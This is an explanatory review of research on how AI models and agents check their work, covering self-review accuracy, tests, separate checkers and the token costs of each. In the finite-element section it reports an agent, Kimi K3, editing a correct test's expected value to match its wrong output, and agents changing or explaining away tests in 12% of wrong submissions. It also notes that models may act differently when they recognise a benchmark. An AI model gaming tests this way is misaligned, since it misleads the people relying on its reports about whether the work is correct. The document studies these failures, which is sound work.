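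Agents didn't test more after failing a stage. Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its tool calls on testing, regardless of whether it had passed or failed the previous stage. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When it did notice, it usually fixed the error (34 of 50 stages).

Three language models labeled the agents' behavior, and one of the researchers labeled 180 stages by hand without seeing the models' labels. The researcher's labels matched the models' on the last test result in 91% of cases and on whether the agent had noticed an earlier error in 93%. The setting is harsher than much ordinary software work, where a user or an existing test suite would often report a failed stage before the agent continued.

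### Checks that pass on wrong work

The finite element method predicts how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving equations for each. A program that uses it can run without errors and still produce plausible but wrong numbers. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave six models 17 such programming tasks, with five attempts at each task in each of two harnesses. The agents submitted 926 finished programs, and 249 of them (27%) were wrong.

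One of the harnesses, SimpleAgent, accepted a program only if the agent had run some code and its latest run had ended without an error. This didn't ensure that the agent had tested the program well, and agents still submitted 146 wrong programs through SimpleAgent, 29% of the total.

Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 wrong submissions to find out how the agents' checking had failed. One submission can appear in several rows.

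| Weakness in checking | Share of wrong submissions |
|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% |
| Test and program shared an error or unproven assumption | 28.5% |
| Agent changed or explained away a test instead of fixing the program | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the program after its last test | 6.0% |
| Test was too lenient to detect a meaningful error | 4.4% |

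GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. More tests on cubes would have used more tokens without exposing the error. GPT-5.6 Luna's test allowed an error larger than the movement being predicted, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. When a correct test exposed a mistake by Kimi K3, the agent changed the expected value to match its wrong output.

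The agents could have avoided some of these failures with little extra compute. Retesting a program after its final change takes one more run, and using a stricter tolerance takes no more compute. Writing tests for the missing shapes and loads takes more tokens, and the agent also has to realize which cases matter.

The study doesn't show how often good checking leads to correct programs, because Hamdi and colleagues didn't analyze the checks behind the 677 correct submissions. Those agents may have used equally narrow tests and still written correct code. The labels also required judgment. Three language models agreed fully on only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth settled the rest. All four were given the correct program, which made missing tests easier for them to spot than for the agent.

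### Agents in teams

Teams of agents don't necessarily do more checking than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compares the two on software and consulting tasks where a careless decision could cause harm. Agents in teams tested for harm less often, discovered it less often and were less likely to fix it when they did discover it. After the analysis accounted for these three behaviors, the difference in safety between single agents and teams was no longer statistically significant.

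The study attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Putting one agent in charge of safety raised the safety score by 0.264. That effect fell to 0.064 after the analysis accounted for testing and for discovering and fixing problems, so about three quarters of the improvement seems to have come from those behaviors. A written safety document raised the score by 0.152, or 0.144 after the same adjustment. The document seems to have made agents choose more cautious designs without making them check more.

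These results are about harm, and agents may divide responsibility differently when they check for ordinary errors. But a short instruction is enough to assign checking to one agent. In ChatDev, where review is a fixed part of the process, agents spent most of their tokens on it. How much a team checks therefore depends partly on whether its harness makes an agent responsible for checking.

### How much of the variation is due to cost

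None of these studies varied the price of tokens, so they can't directly measure how price affects checking. They do show large differences in checking that price doesn't explain. In Canedo's experiment, agents with the same tools and turn limit ranged from always running the demo to never running it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly the same number of tokens per trial, yet GPT-5 ran the demo in about half of its trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none.

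The harness can change how much an agent checks its work, even when the model and effort level stay the same. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Opus 4.8 at high effort used 3.9% of its actions to inspect its changes in a simple command-line harness, but 1.3% in Claude Code. Claude Code's tools may give the agent some of the same information automatically, so the agent didn't necessarily know less about its changes there.

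Cost could still affect these habits through training, for example through the length penalties described earlier. OpenAI's newer models do take fewer actions, with the average per run falling from 24.4 for GPT-5.4 to 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of actions spent inspecting changes rose from 6.9% to 11.4%, so the number of inspections per run fell only slightly, from about 1.7 to 1.5, while the total number of actions nearly halved. Anthropic's models don't show a steady decline. Opus 4.6 averaged 47.2 actions, Opus 4.8 averaged 33.2, and Opus 5 averaged 47.6.

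In the finite element study, each attempt was limited to two million tokens and two hours, and 83 of the 510 attempts in the second harness, OpenHands, reached one of those limits. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five attempts when it had to answer in a single response. In OpenHands, where it could run and revise its code, it used up its tokens on that task all five times without submitting a program. Hamdi and colleagues don't report how many of those tokens went to checks.

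The amount of checking may also differ between benchmark runs and commercial use. Agents may check more in benchmark runs because the researchers pay for the tokens and nobody is waiting for the answer. In commercial use, a company can require tests before it accepts a change, and a user can ask for another check, so agents may end up checking more than they do in a benchmark. Badertdinov and Golubev add that a model may recognize a benchmark and behave differently on it. Vanik's Claude Code logs come from real work, but the published counts leave out tests. To isolate the effect of cost, a company could randomly vary the token budget across similar customer tasks and count the checks in each group.

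## What a model gains by reviewing its own answer without new evidence

The number of checks an agent runs doesn't show how much they improve its accuracy. Researchers have measured this most directly for reviews done without new evidence. They give a model questions with known answers, ask it to review each of its replies, and count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong. Most of these experiments use short, self-contained questions, so the rates may differ in long agent runs.

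### The 2023 finding and what has changed

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again. On a sample of 200 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, dropping from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. No model improved on any of the benchmarks.

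Huang and colleagues found that some experiments in which other researchers had reported large gains from the same kind of review had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose to 89.7%, because the review stopped at every right answer and so couldn't change it to a wrong one. In another case, the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. Once the first prompt included them, review lowered the score. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

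*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that unaided review works with a neutral prompt and a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness in the output. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, since Huang and colleagues had run two of their four models at zero and both did worse after reviewing their answers. Training has probably mattered more. Developers now train reasoning models to check their work as they write. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without that training can recover when researchers plant an error in their reasoning.

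Some newer models do gain from a separate review. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The largest gains came on SAT problems, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. These problems are hard to solve but easy to check by substituting the values. Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gained only 1.1 to 1.4 points. Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns.

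Results for open models are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 of them on GSM8K, on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and on questions about cause and effect. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. Zhang also gave 11 models five different review instructions on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, while those that pushed the model to switch answers added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

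The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for models in general, but a developer still can't assume that a review will help. The strongest model in these two studies, Gemini 3 Pro, predates the Gemini 4 models now on sale.

### Reviewing compared with a longer first attempt

A review can seem to help simply because it gives the model more tokens. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, tested this with SEVRA, software that decides after each answer whether the model should review it. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and capped its first attempt at 4,096 tokens. For the review, they prompted the model to run at least two checks suited to the answer, such as substituting it back into the problem or solving the problem another way, and to change the answer only if a check failed. The model had no tools to help with the review.

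They compared four policies on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder math problems. Depending on the policy, the model kept its first answer, reviewed every answer, reviewed only the answers SEVRA selected, or made one attempt with twice the token cap and no review. On CommonsenseQA, they compared reviewing every answer with a vote among five answers.

| Benchmark | Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
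|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | First answer | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| MATH500 | Review every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| MATH500 | Review selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| MATH500 | Longer first attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 |
| GSM8K | First answer | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| GSM8K | Review every answer | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| GSM8K | Review selected answers | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| GSM8K | Longer first attempt | 94.5% | 1,157 |
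| CommonsenseQA | First answer | 76.5% | 2,234 |
| CommonsenseQA | Review every answer | 72.3% | 4,794 |
| CommonsenseQA | Vote among five answers | 78.4% | 11,343 |

Reviewing every answer raised accuracy by 16.5 points on MATH500, left it unchanged on GSM8K and lowered it by 4.2 points on CommonsenseQA. On both math sets, the longer first attempt matched the best review policy and used fewer tokens. On GSM8K, it also used slightly fewer tokens than the short attempt. When an attempt ended without a final answer, the software made an extra request to extract one, and the higher token cap made this necessary less often.

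Most of the gain on MATH500 came from finishing incomplete answers. The first attempt hit its token cap on 227 of the 500 problems, and these account for 200 of the 205 wrong answers. Review raised accuracy on these problems from 11.9% to 48.7%. On the 273 problems where the model had finished its first attempt, review lowered accuracy slightly, from 98.2% to 97.8%. It also lowered accuracy on finished GSM8K answers, from 95.7% to 94.6%.

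Raising the token cap means fewer attempts are cut off. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 59% at 4,096 tokens to 68% at 6,144 and 76% at 8,192, while the share of attempts that hit the cap fell from 45% to 23%. Accuracy may well keep rising with higher caps, since almost a quarter of the attempts were still cut off.

On MATH500, the review added 3,812 tokens per question, almost five times the 811 added by the longer attempt. At Fable 5.2's output price, that is about $0.15 and $0.03. At these success rates, reviewing every answer would be worth the cost if an error cost more than about $0.92, compared with about $0.19 for the longer attempt. On CommonsenseQA, the vote would be worth the cost only if an error cost more than about $19. These figures are slightly too high because some of the tokens are input tokens, which cost less.

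SEVRA used a small language model, trained to predict which answers a review would repair, to choose what to review. It reviewed 48% of the answers on MATH500 and 3% on GSM8K. Compared with reviewing everything, this cut harmful flips from 2.2% of questions to 1.0% on MATH500 and eliminated them on GSM8K. A simpler version, which used facts such as the token count and whether the model had finished answering, did nearly as well, so much of the benefit comes from noticing which attempts ran out of tokens.

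These results come from one small model with a low token limit, so they can't show how much a review would help a frontier model with a higher one. They do show that researchers must compare a review with a longer first attempt before crediting the gain to checking. Stav and colleagues did not make this comparison, so some of the gains they found may also come from the extra tokens. In Zhang's data, one reasoning model ran out of reasoning tokens on about half of its first answers to GSM8K.

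### Measured fix and flip rates

The three studies report enough to calculate the rates in the earlier rule for when a check helps. On MATH500, for example, Qwen3-4B got 41.0% of the questions wrong at first. Review spoiled 2.2% of all answers but still raised accuracy by 16.5 points, so it must have fixed 18.7% of all answers. It therefore fixed 46% of the wrong answers (d) and spoiled 3.7% of the right ones (f). The fifth column gives the rule's break-even error rate, f / (d + f).

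| Model and task | Wrong at first | Wrong answers fixed (d) | Right answers spoiled (f) | Review helps if error rate is above | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 41.0% | 46% | 3.7% | 8% | +16.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 6.6% | 19% | 1.3% | 6.6% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 23.5% | 8% | 8% | 51% | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 35% | 19% | 35% | +25.5 |
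| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 10.7% | 35% | 5.4% | 13% | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 24.4% | 74% | 0% | 0% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH open questions | 71.3% | 14% | 24% | 63% | +3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open questions | 19.1% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% | +1.4 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Yet the larger model lost accuracy, while the smaller one gained 25.5 points. The larger model was right 89% of the time to begin with, so it had many more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix.

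Reviews don't necessarily become harmful as models improve. On the open BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro fixed a smaller share of its errors than Haiku 4.5 did, but it spoiled only one in 200 of its right answers, while Haiku spoiled about one in four. Gemini's error rate was still well above the level below which a review would lower its accuracy. For a strong model, how often it spoils right answers may matter more than how often it fixes wrong ones, because most of its answers are right.

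The fix rate in the table varies from 8% to 74%, and the task seems to explain much of that variation. SAT answers are easy to check by substitution. On CommonsenseQA, the model has nothing to calculate and several options can look plausible, which is how Huang and colleagues explained GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on those questions. Within BBEH, Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the subtasks that two language models had rated as easier to verify (correlation 0.65).

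### Reflection inside a single answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep going over it before they reply. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this reflection achieves. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems, and used another language model to find every point where a response stated a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

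More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) likewise found that 85% to 95% of the rechecks in Qwen3-8B's reasoning only confirmed earlier steps.

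A model that is right 85% of the time has nothing to correct in most of its answers, so even a perfect check would usually confirm them. A high share of confirmations therefore doesn't prove that the reflection is wasted. Removing the reflection is a more useful test. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector that stopped Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer. Tokens fell by 30%, from 15,125 to 10,601 per question, but accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means errors rose by a quarter. At Fable 5.2's output price, the tokens saved would be worth $0.18 per question, so cutting the reflection would lose money overall if an error cost more than about $4.80.

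A less strict version allowed more reflection on problems that seemed likely to need it. It saved 24.5% of the tokens and lost 2.9 points. In both versions, the detector may have stopped some answers too early, which would make reflection look more valuable than it is.

Models change strategy during reasoning even less often, and doing so doesn't usually help. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied more than a million reasoning traces from small models. The models switched strategy partway through 6.3% of the traces, and those traces tended to be less accurate. The switch may be a sign of a hard problem rather than the cause of the error. When the researchers told an uncertain model to reconsider, its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 8.4 points.

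Reflection may be more useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning examples that contained either one possible answer or six. The examples with six raised final accuracy by about 4 points more than those with one, and nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) had models generate and review their own training examples, then trained them on the ones that passed. In most settings, this worked better than running the same review on every question, and the trained model needed only one request per question. A developer can therefore do some of the checking once, in training, and give users better answers without reviewing each one.

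### Judging several answers

A model can also write several answers and review them to pick the best. The main alternative is a vote, which spends all the tokens on answers and none on reviewing them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal compute. If each review is λ times as long as an answer, then S answers with V reviews each cost

S × (1 + λV),

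measured in answers. In their main experiment, the small model Llama 3.1 8B reviewed each answer 32 times, and each review could be twice as long as the answer. One reviewed answer then costs as much as 65 unreviewed ones.

Singhi and colleagues found that reviewing easily beat voting when both used the same number of answers, and that it matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many. When they also counted the compute used for the reviews, voting did better at most compute budgets. On one set of math problems, reviewing needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%.

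| Model and task | Compute to match voting | Compute to beat it | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, competition math | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, so the pattern isn't limited to models that answer without reasoning at length. Reviews did better on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. Fine-tuning the model to judge answers also helped, cutting the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16. Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of answers faster than the number of reviews per answer, even when the budget is large. For Llama 3.1 8B, a hundredfold increase in compute would call for about 14 times as many answers and six times as many reviews of each.

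These results apply to tasks with short answers. Voting is harder with code, so a model's own judgment is more useful there. In *V1* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 solutions to each coding problem and compared them in pairs. On hard problems, where a single attempt succeeded 40.2% of the time, choosing this way raised accuracy to 63.9%. Most reviews of a single answer do much less well, and this method needed no outside evidence. It probably works partly because the model only has to pick the better of two answers, and the differences between them can point to a mistake.

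### When the curve rises, flattens or falls

An accuracy-spend curve for repeated reviews depends on the same two rates. If a share a of the answers is right before a review, the share that is right afterwards is

a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that if each review has a constant probability d of correcting a wrong answer and a constant probability f of spoiling a right one, accuracy after many reviews approaches d / (d + f), regardless of where it started. Each review multiplies the gap between accuracy and this limit by 1 − d − f. Accuracy rises if it starts below the limit, stays flat if it starts there, and falls if it starts above.

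Reviewing its own answers raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500, left it unchanged on GSM8K and lowered it on CommonsenseQA. The rates at which the model corrected wrong answers and changed right ones to wrong imply a level that its accuracy would approach over repeated reviews. On MATH500 that level is 92%, compared with a starting accuracy of 59.0%. On GSM8K it is 93.4%, the same as the starting accuracy, so the corrections and new errors canceled out. On CommonsenseQA it is only 49%, and if the rates stayed the same, five reviews would lower accuracy from 76.5% to about 61%.

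Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models over five rounds of review, and the curves they predicted from a single round closely matched the measured ones. But the models were from the generation of GPT-4 Turbo, and the fix rate may not stay constant for every kind of error. On MATH500, most of the fixes came from the model finishing an attempt that had been cut off, which it needs to do only once per question, so the real curve would probably flatten well below 92%.

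The errors that survive a review also tend to be the harder ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared several models over repeated reviews. GPT-3.5 kept improving through three rounds and corrected 68% of its errors, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 20% and stopped improving after the first round. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often involved the logic or setup of the problem. A model can find an arithmetic mistake by redoing the calculation, but if it has misunderstood the problem, it will probably misunderstand it again.

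*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this kind of error can be removed with more compute. Two small open models wrote 128 answers to each problem, then scored them repeatedly. The researchers counted how often a wrong answer scored at least as high as a right one, and separated random mistakes, which vary between scorings, from systematic ones, which recur.

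Suppose a model compares a right answer with a wrong one on each of four problems. On three of them, it prefers the wrong answer 30% of the time, and on the fourth, 70% of the time. On average, a single comparison is wrong 40% of the time. If the model repeats each comparison many times and takes the majority, it will get the first three problems right and the fourth wrong. The error rate falls to 25% and stays there, however many comparisons the user pays for.

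Buvanesh and colleagues found the same pattern. More scoring steadily reduced random errors, while systematic errors fell at first and then leveled off. They estimate that systematic errors make up 91% to 99% of the error that remains as compute grows. Scoring answers in random groups of four raised accuracy by up to 7 points over the best earlier method, with less compute. The models' choices were still 14.3 points less accurate than a perfect judge's would have been with the same answers.

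Frontier models could also score higher if a better judge chose among their attempts. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agent tasks, GPT-6 Astra is 13.0 percentage points more likely to succeed at least once in five attempts than in a single attempt, and Claude Fable 5.1 is 20.9 points more likely. A model reviewing its own attempts without new evidence can gain only on tasks where it tends to prefer the attempt that worked.

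## What agents gain from tests, tools and separate checkers

Evidence-based checks can expose mistakes that a model keeps missing when it reviews its own work, but they use part of the inference budget and can also be wrong.

### The smallest budget that can pay for a check

In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) compared a plain system with one that plans, checks and repairs. They gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about company financial reports. Each question needed at least two steps of arithmetic. The plain version retrieved some evidence and answered in a single call. The checking version made a planning call to decide what to search for, then wrote candidate answers one at a time and submitted the first that passed a set of rules.

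The rules checked that the cited evidence existed, that the arithmetic gave the stated result, and that the units, company and period matched. They had no access to the right answer. When a candidate failed and enough budget remained, the model could use the findings to repair it.

Both versions ran at 14 budgets between 250 and 42,000 output-equivalent tokens. An input token costs a sixth as much as an output token on this model, so it counts as about 0.17 output-equivalent tokens.

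| Budget | Plain answer | Plan, check and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

The checking version failed at 1,000 tokens because the harness blocked any call whose prompt and longest possible output wouldn't fit in the remaining budget, and the planning call almost never left enough room for an answer. If planning uses F tokens and an answer uses A, a system that plans first needs a budget of F + A to produce an answer, while a plain call needs only A. A harness that wrote an answer first and used any remaining tokens to check it would at least have had something to submit.

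The threshold budget of 1,500 output-equivalent tokens costs less than a cent on this model, so few agents would have less than that for a whole task. An agent could still run into the same problem near the end of a long run, when little of its budget remains.

The system's 3.4-point lead at 1,500 tokens more likely came from planning, which improves what the system retrieves, than from checking. At that budget it could write only one candidate and make no repairs, so a failed check couldn't lead to a better answer. At larger budgets, the lead stayed between 3 and 5 points, even though the largest allowed nine candidates and five repairs. If planning was worth 3.4 points at every budget, checking, repairs and extra candidates together added less than 2 points. This estimate is rough because Nolasque and colleagues didn't test the parts separately.

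The plain version nearly doubled its accuracy when its budget rose from 1,500 to 42,000 tokens, without checking anything. The larger budget let it retrieve up to 18 pieces of evidence instead of two. On these questions, gathering more evidence before answering improved accuracy much more than checking afterwards did.

### Answers that are easier to confirm than to find

A check is more worthwhile when it takes much less computation than the work. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents that search the web. In one question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard search problems, the agent must identify a video game from 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book, the third inspired a later sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. An agent may have to look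 through many series to find the game, but once it has a candidate, it can confirm each condition with a few searches.

The researchers turned each search agent into a checker by changing its instructions. The checker searched for evidence on each condition and gave the proposed answer a confidence score. The researchers then measured the average number of tool calls used for solving and for checking.

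| Model | BrowseComp: solve | BrowseComp: check | GAIA: solve | GAIA: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

On BrowseComp, solving took 2.5 to 4.2 times as many calls as checking. This made checks a far better use of extra calls than more attempts. In the comparison below, the agent starts with a vote among several attempts, then either makes more attempts and votes again or checks the answers it already has.

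| Model | Extra calls go to | Extra calls | Accuracy | Points per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | more attempts | 560 | 35.7% to 40.8% | 0.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | checks | 100 | 35.7% to 45% | 9.3 |
| K2 | more attempts | 370 | 10% to 15.2% | 1.4 |
| K2 | checks | 77 | 10% to 18% | 10.4 |

Each extra call raised accuracy seven to ten times as much when it was used for checking as when it was not. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test had only 100 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by a full percentage point.

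Additional checking soon brought smaller gains in accuracy. In another comparison with GLM-4.5, voting among eight attempts gave 30.6% accuracy. The first 50 calls used for checks raised this to 39%, and another 164 raised it only to 42%. K2 gained 8 points from its first 92 calls and 2 more from the next 116. Its most expensive setting, which checked each answer several times, scored a point below the level reached with those 208 calls.

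This advantage is much smaller on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. K2 needed 94% as many calls to check an answer there as to find one, so an agent could make another attempt with only slightly more calls than a check. On a fourth benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, Zeng and colleagues judged solving and checking about equally hard and used the extra compute only for more attempts. Accuracy still rose by 3 to 17.5 points, depending on the model.

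Checking work can cost more than doing it. A model can write a program quickly, but it may take a full security audit to show that the program has no exploitable flaw. A cheap test of the main feature provides little evidence of that, so the cost of a check depends on which error the user wants to rule out.

### Separate checkers on longer tasks

Office work often lacks a test suite but usually has source files. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 produce reports, spreadsheets and code on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. Each model then had to pick the best of its own attempts or improve on it, without seeing the answers or the grading criteria.

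| How the final version was produced | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| A judge reads the ten attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| A judge compares attempts in pairs | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| A checker can also open the source files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| The checker also has a set procedure and a list of common faults | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| The checker also revises the chosen attempt | 53.4 | 56.1 |

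The figures are average benchmark scores. A judge that compared attempts in pairs barely improved when it also had access to the source files. The gain was larger when the checker also had instructions on what to look for, such as whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. Checking against evidence can therefore add little if the model doesn't know which evidence to look for.

In this procedure, the checker settles points on which the attempts disagree and looks for evidence against points on which they all agree. The second job matters because agreement doesn't reliably show that an answer is right. On one of the benchmarks, 34% of the values that all ten Opus 4.8 attempts shared were wrong, and no vote could have corrected them. Where attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

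The checker never rejected a correct shared claim, so this part of the process caused no harmful flips. But it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of those misses, it checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step.

Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each. At that rate, nine extra attempts cost about $35 per task, not counting the cost of checking them. If we treat each point of benchmark score as one more correct task in a hundred, a gain of a little over six points is worth the money only when an error costs more than about $550. An error that expensive is plausible in a legal memo but not in a routine spreadsheet.

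A checker can also work alongside the agent and report problems before the agent finishes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, attached one to OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent submits claims as it works, and the checker tests them in the background and returns any counterexample. One part of the checker draws up the requirements from the task description alone, not the agent's account of its work. This keeps the agent from replacing the real goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given.

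| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the checker | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the right one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The checker disproved the answer with an analytical argument, and the agent corrected it.

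The checker made runs take about ten times as long, and the plain agent didn't get the same extra compute, so some of the gain may come from working longer. Each version attempted each task only once. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks only with the checker and six only without it. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 20.

In a second experiment, the checker chose among five finished attempts at each task. On the 36 tasks with both passing and failing attempts, it succeeded on 30, while a judge using the same model to read the transcripts succeeded on 24. The scoring may favor the checker, because a task counted as a success if any attempt tied for first place had passed. A checker with only five possible verdicts probably produces more ties than a judge with a fine-grained score. In its six failures, the checker twice approved wrong work, twice rejected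 the only right attempt because it read a requirement too literally, and twice couldn't run the decisive test.

### Tests that coding agents write

Coding agents can create their own evidence by writing tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied whether this helps by changing the instructions given to four models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. They told the two models that nearly always wrote tests not to write any, and the other two, which wrote tests less often, to write at least one new test file per issue.

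| Model | Instruction | Issues on which it started or stopped writing test files | Issues solved, before and after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | don't write tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | don't write tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

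None of the differences in solved issues is statistically significant, while Kimi K2 Thinking used half as many input tokens. However, the experiment can't establish that the tests were a waste. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of issues solved runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. All four models could also still run the project's existing tests and try out code on the command line, so the experiment measures only the value of new test files.

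Even a small drop in the share of issues solved could outweigh the savings. Kimi K2 Thinking saved about 328,000 input tokens and 6,400 output tokens per issue, which would cost about $0.32 at Fable 5.2's prices with all the input cached. If the 2.6-point drop is real, the tests are worth writing whenever an unsolved issue costs more than about $12, but if the true difference is zero, they aren't worth writing however much an unsolved issue costs.

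The effect may be weak partly because the tests are poor. *REAgent* (2026) counts a generated test script as correct if it reproduces the original bug, passes once the known fix is in place and doesn't fail on behavior that should stay the same. Only 13% of scripts that models wrote without extra guidance met that standard. A more elaborate method that improves the tests over several rounds raised the share to between 23% and 46%. Incorrect tests can lead an agent to break correct code or accept faulty code.

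Many of these files also leave the model to judge the results. Chen and colleagues counted print statements, which display a value, and assertions, which fail automatically if a condition doesn't hold. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and five assertions per solved issue. A printed value gives the model new evidence, but the model still has to recognize when the value is wrong.

### More attempts and longer runs

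An agent that can't write a reliable test can still try the task several times. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a mixture of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks, with the tools for all of them available at once. When agents made four attempts instead of one, the chance that at least one was right rose by about half. But the agents often failed to pick the right attempt, and in some cases their accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew. As an outside judge, GPT-5 generally did no better than the models did when judging their own work.

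Li and colleagues also made agents keep working until they had filled a set amount of context. Accuracy usually improved at first, then leveled off or fell. For the open model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the last significant gain came at 112,000 tokens. Feedback from GPT-5 raised scores, most clearly in coding, but scores still leveled off or fell as the budget grew. Some of the variation is random, because the researchers started a new run for each larger budget.

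Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern with search agents. When GLM-4.5 tried to stop, telling it once to keep searching raised its accuracy on BrowseComp from 19% to 27%, but repeating the instruction eventually lowered it. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may stay accurate for longer.

### Why an imperfect checker sets a ceiling

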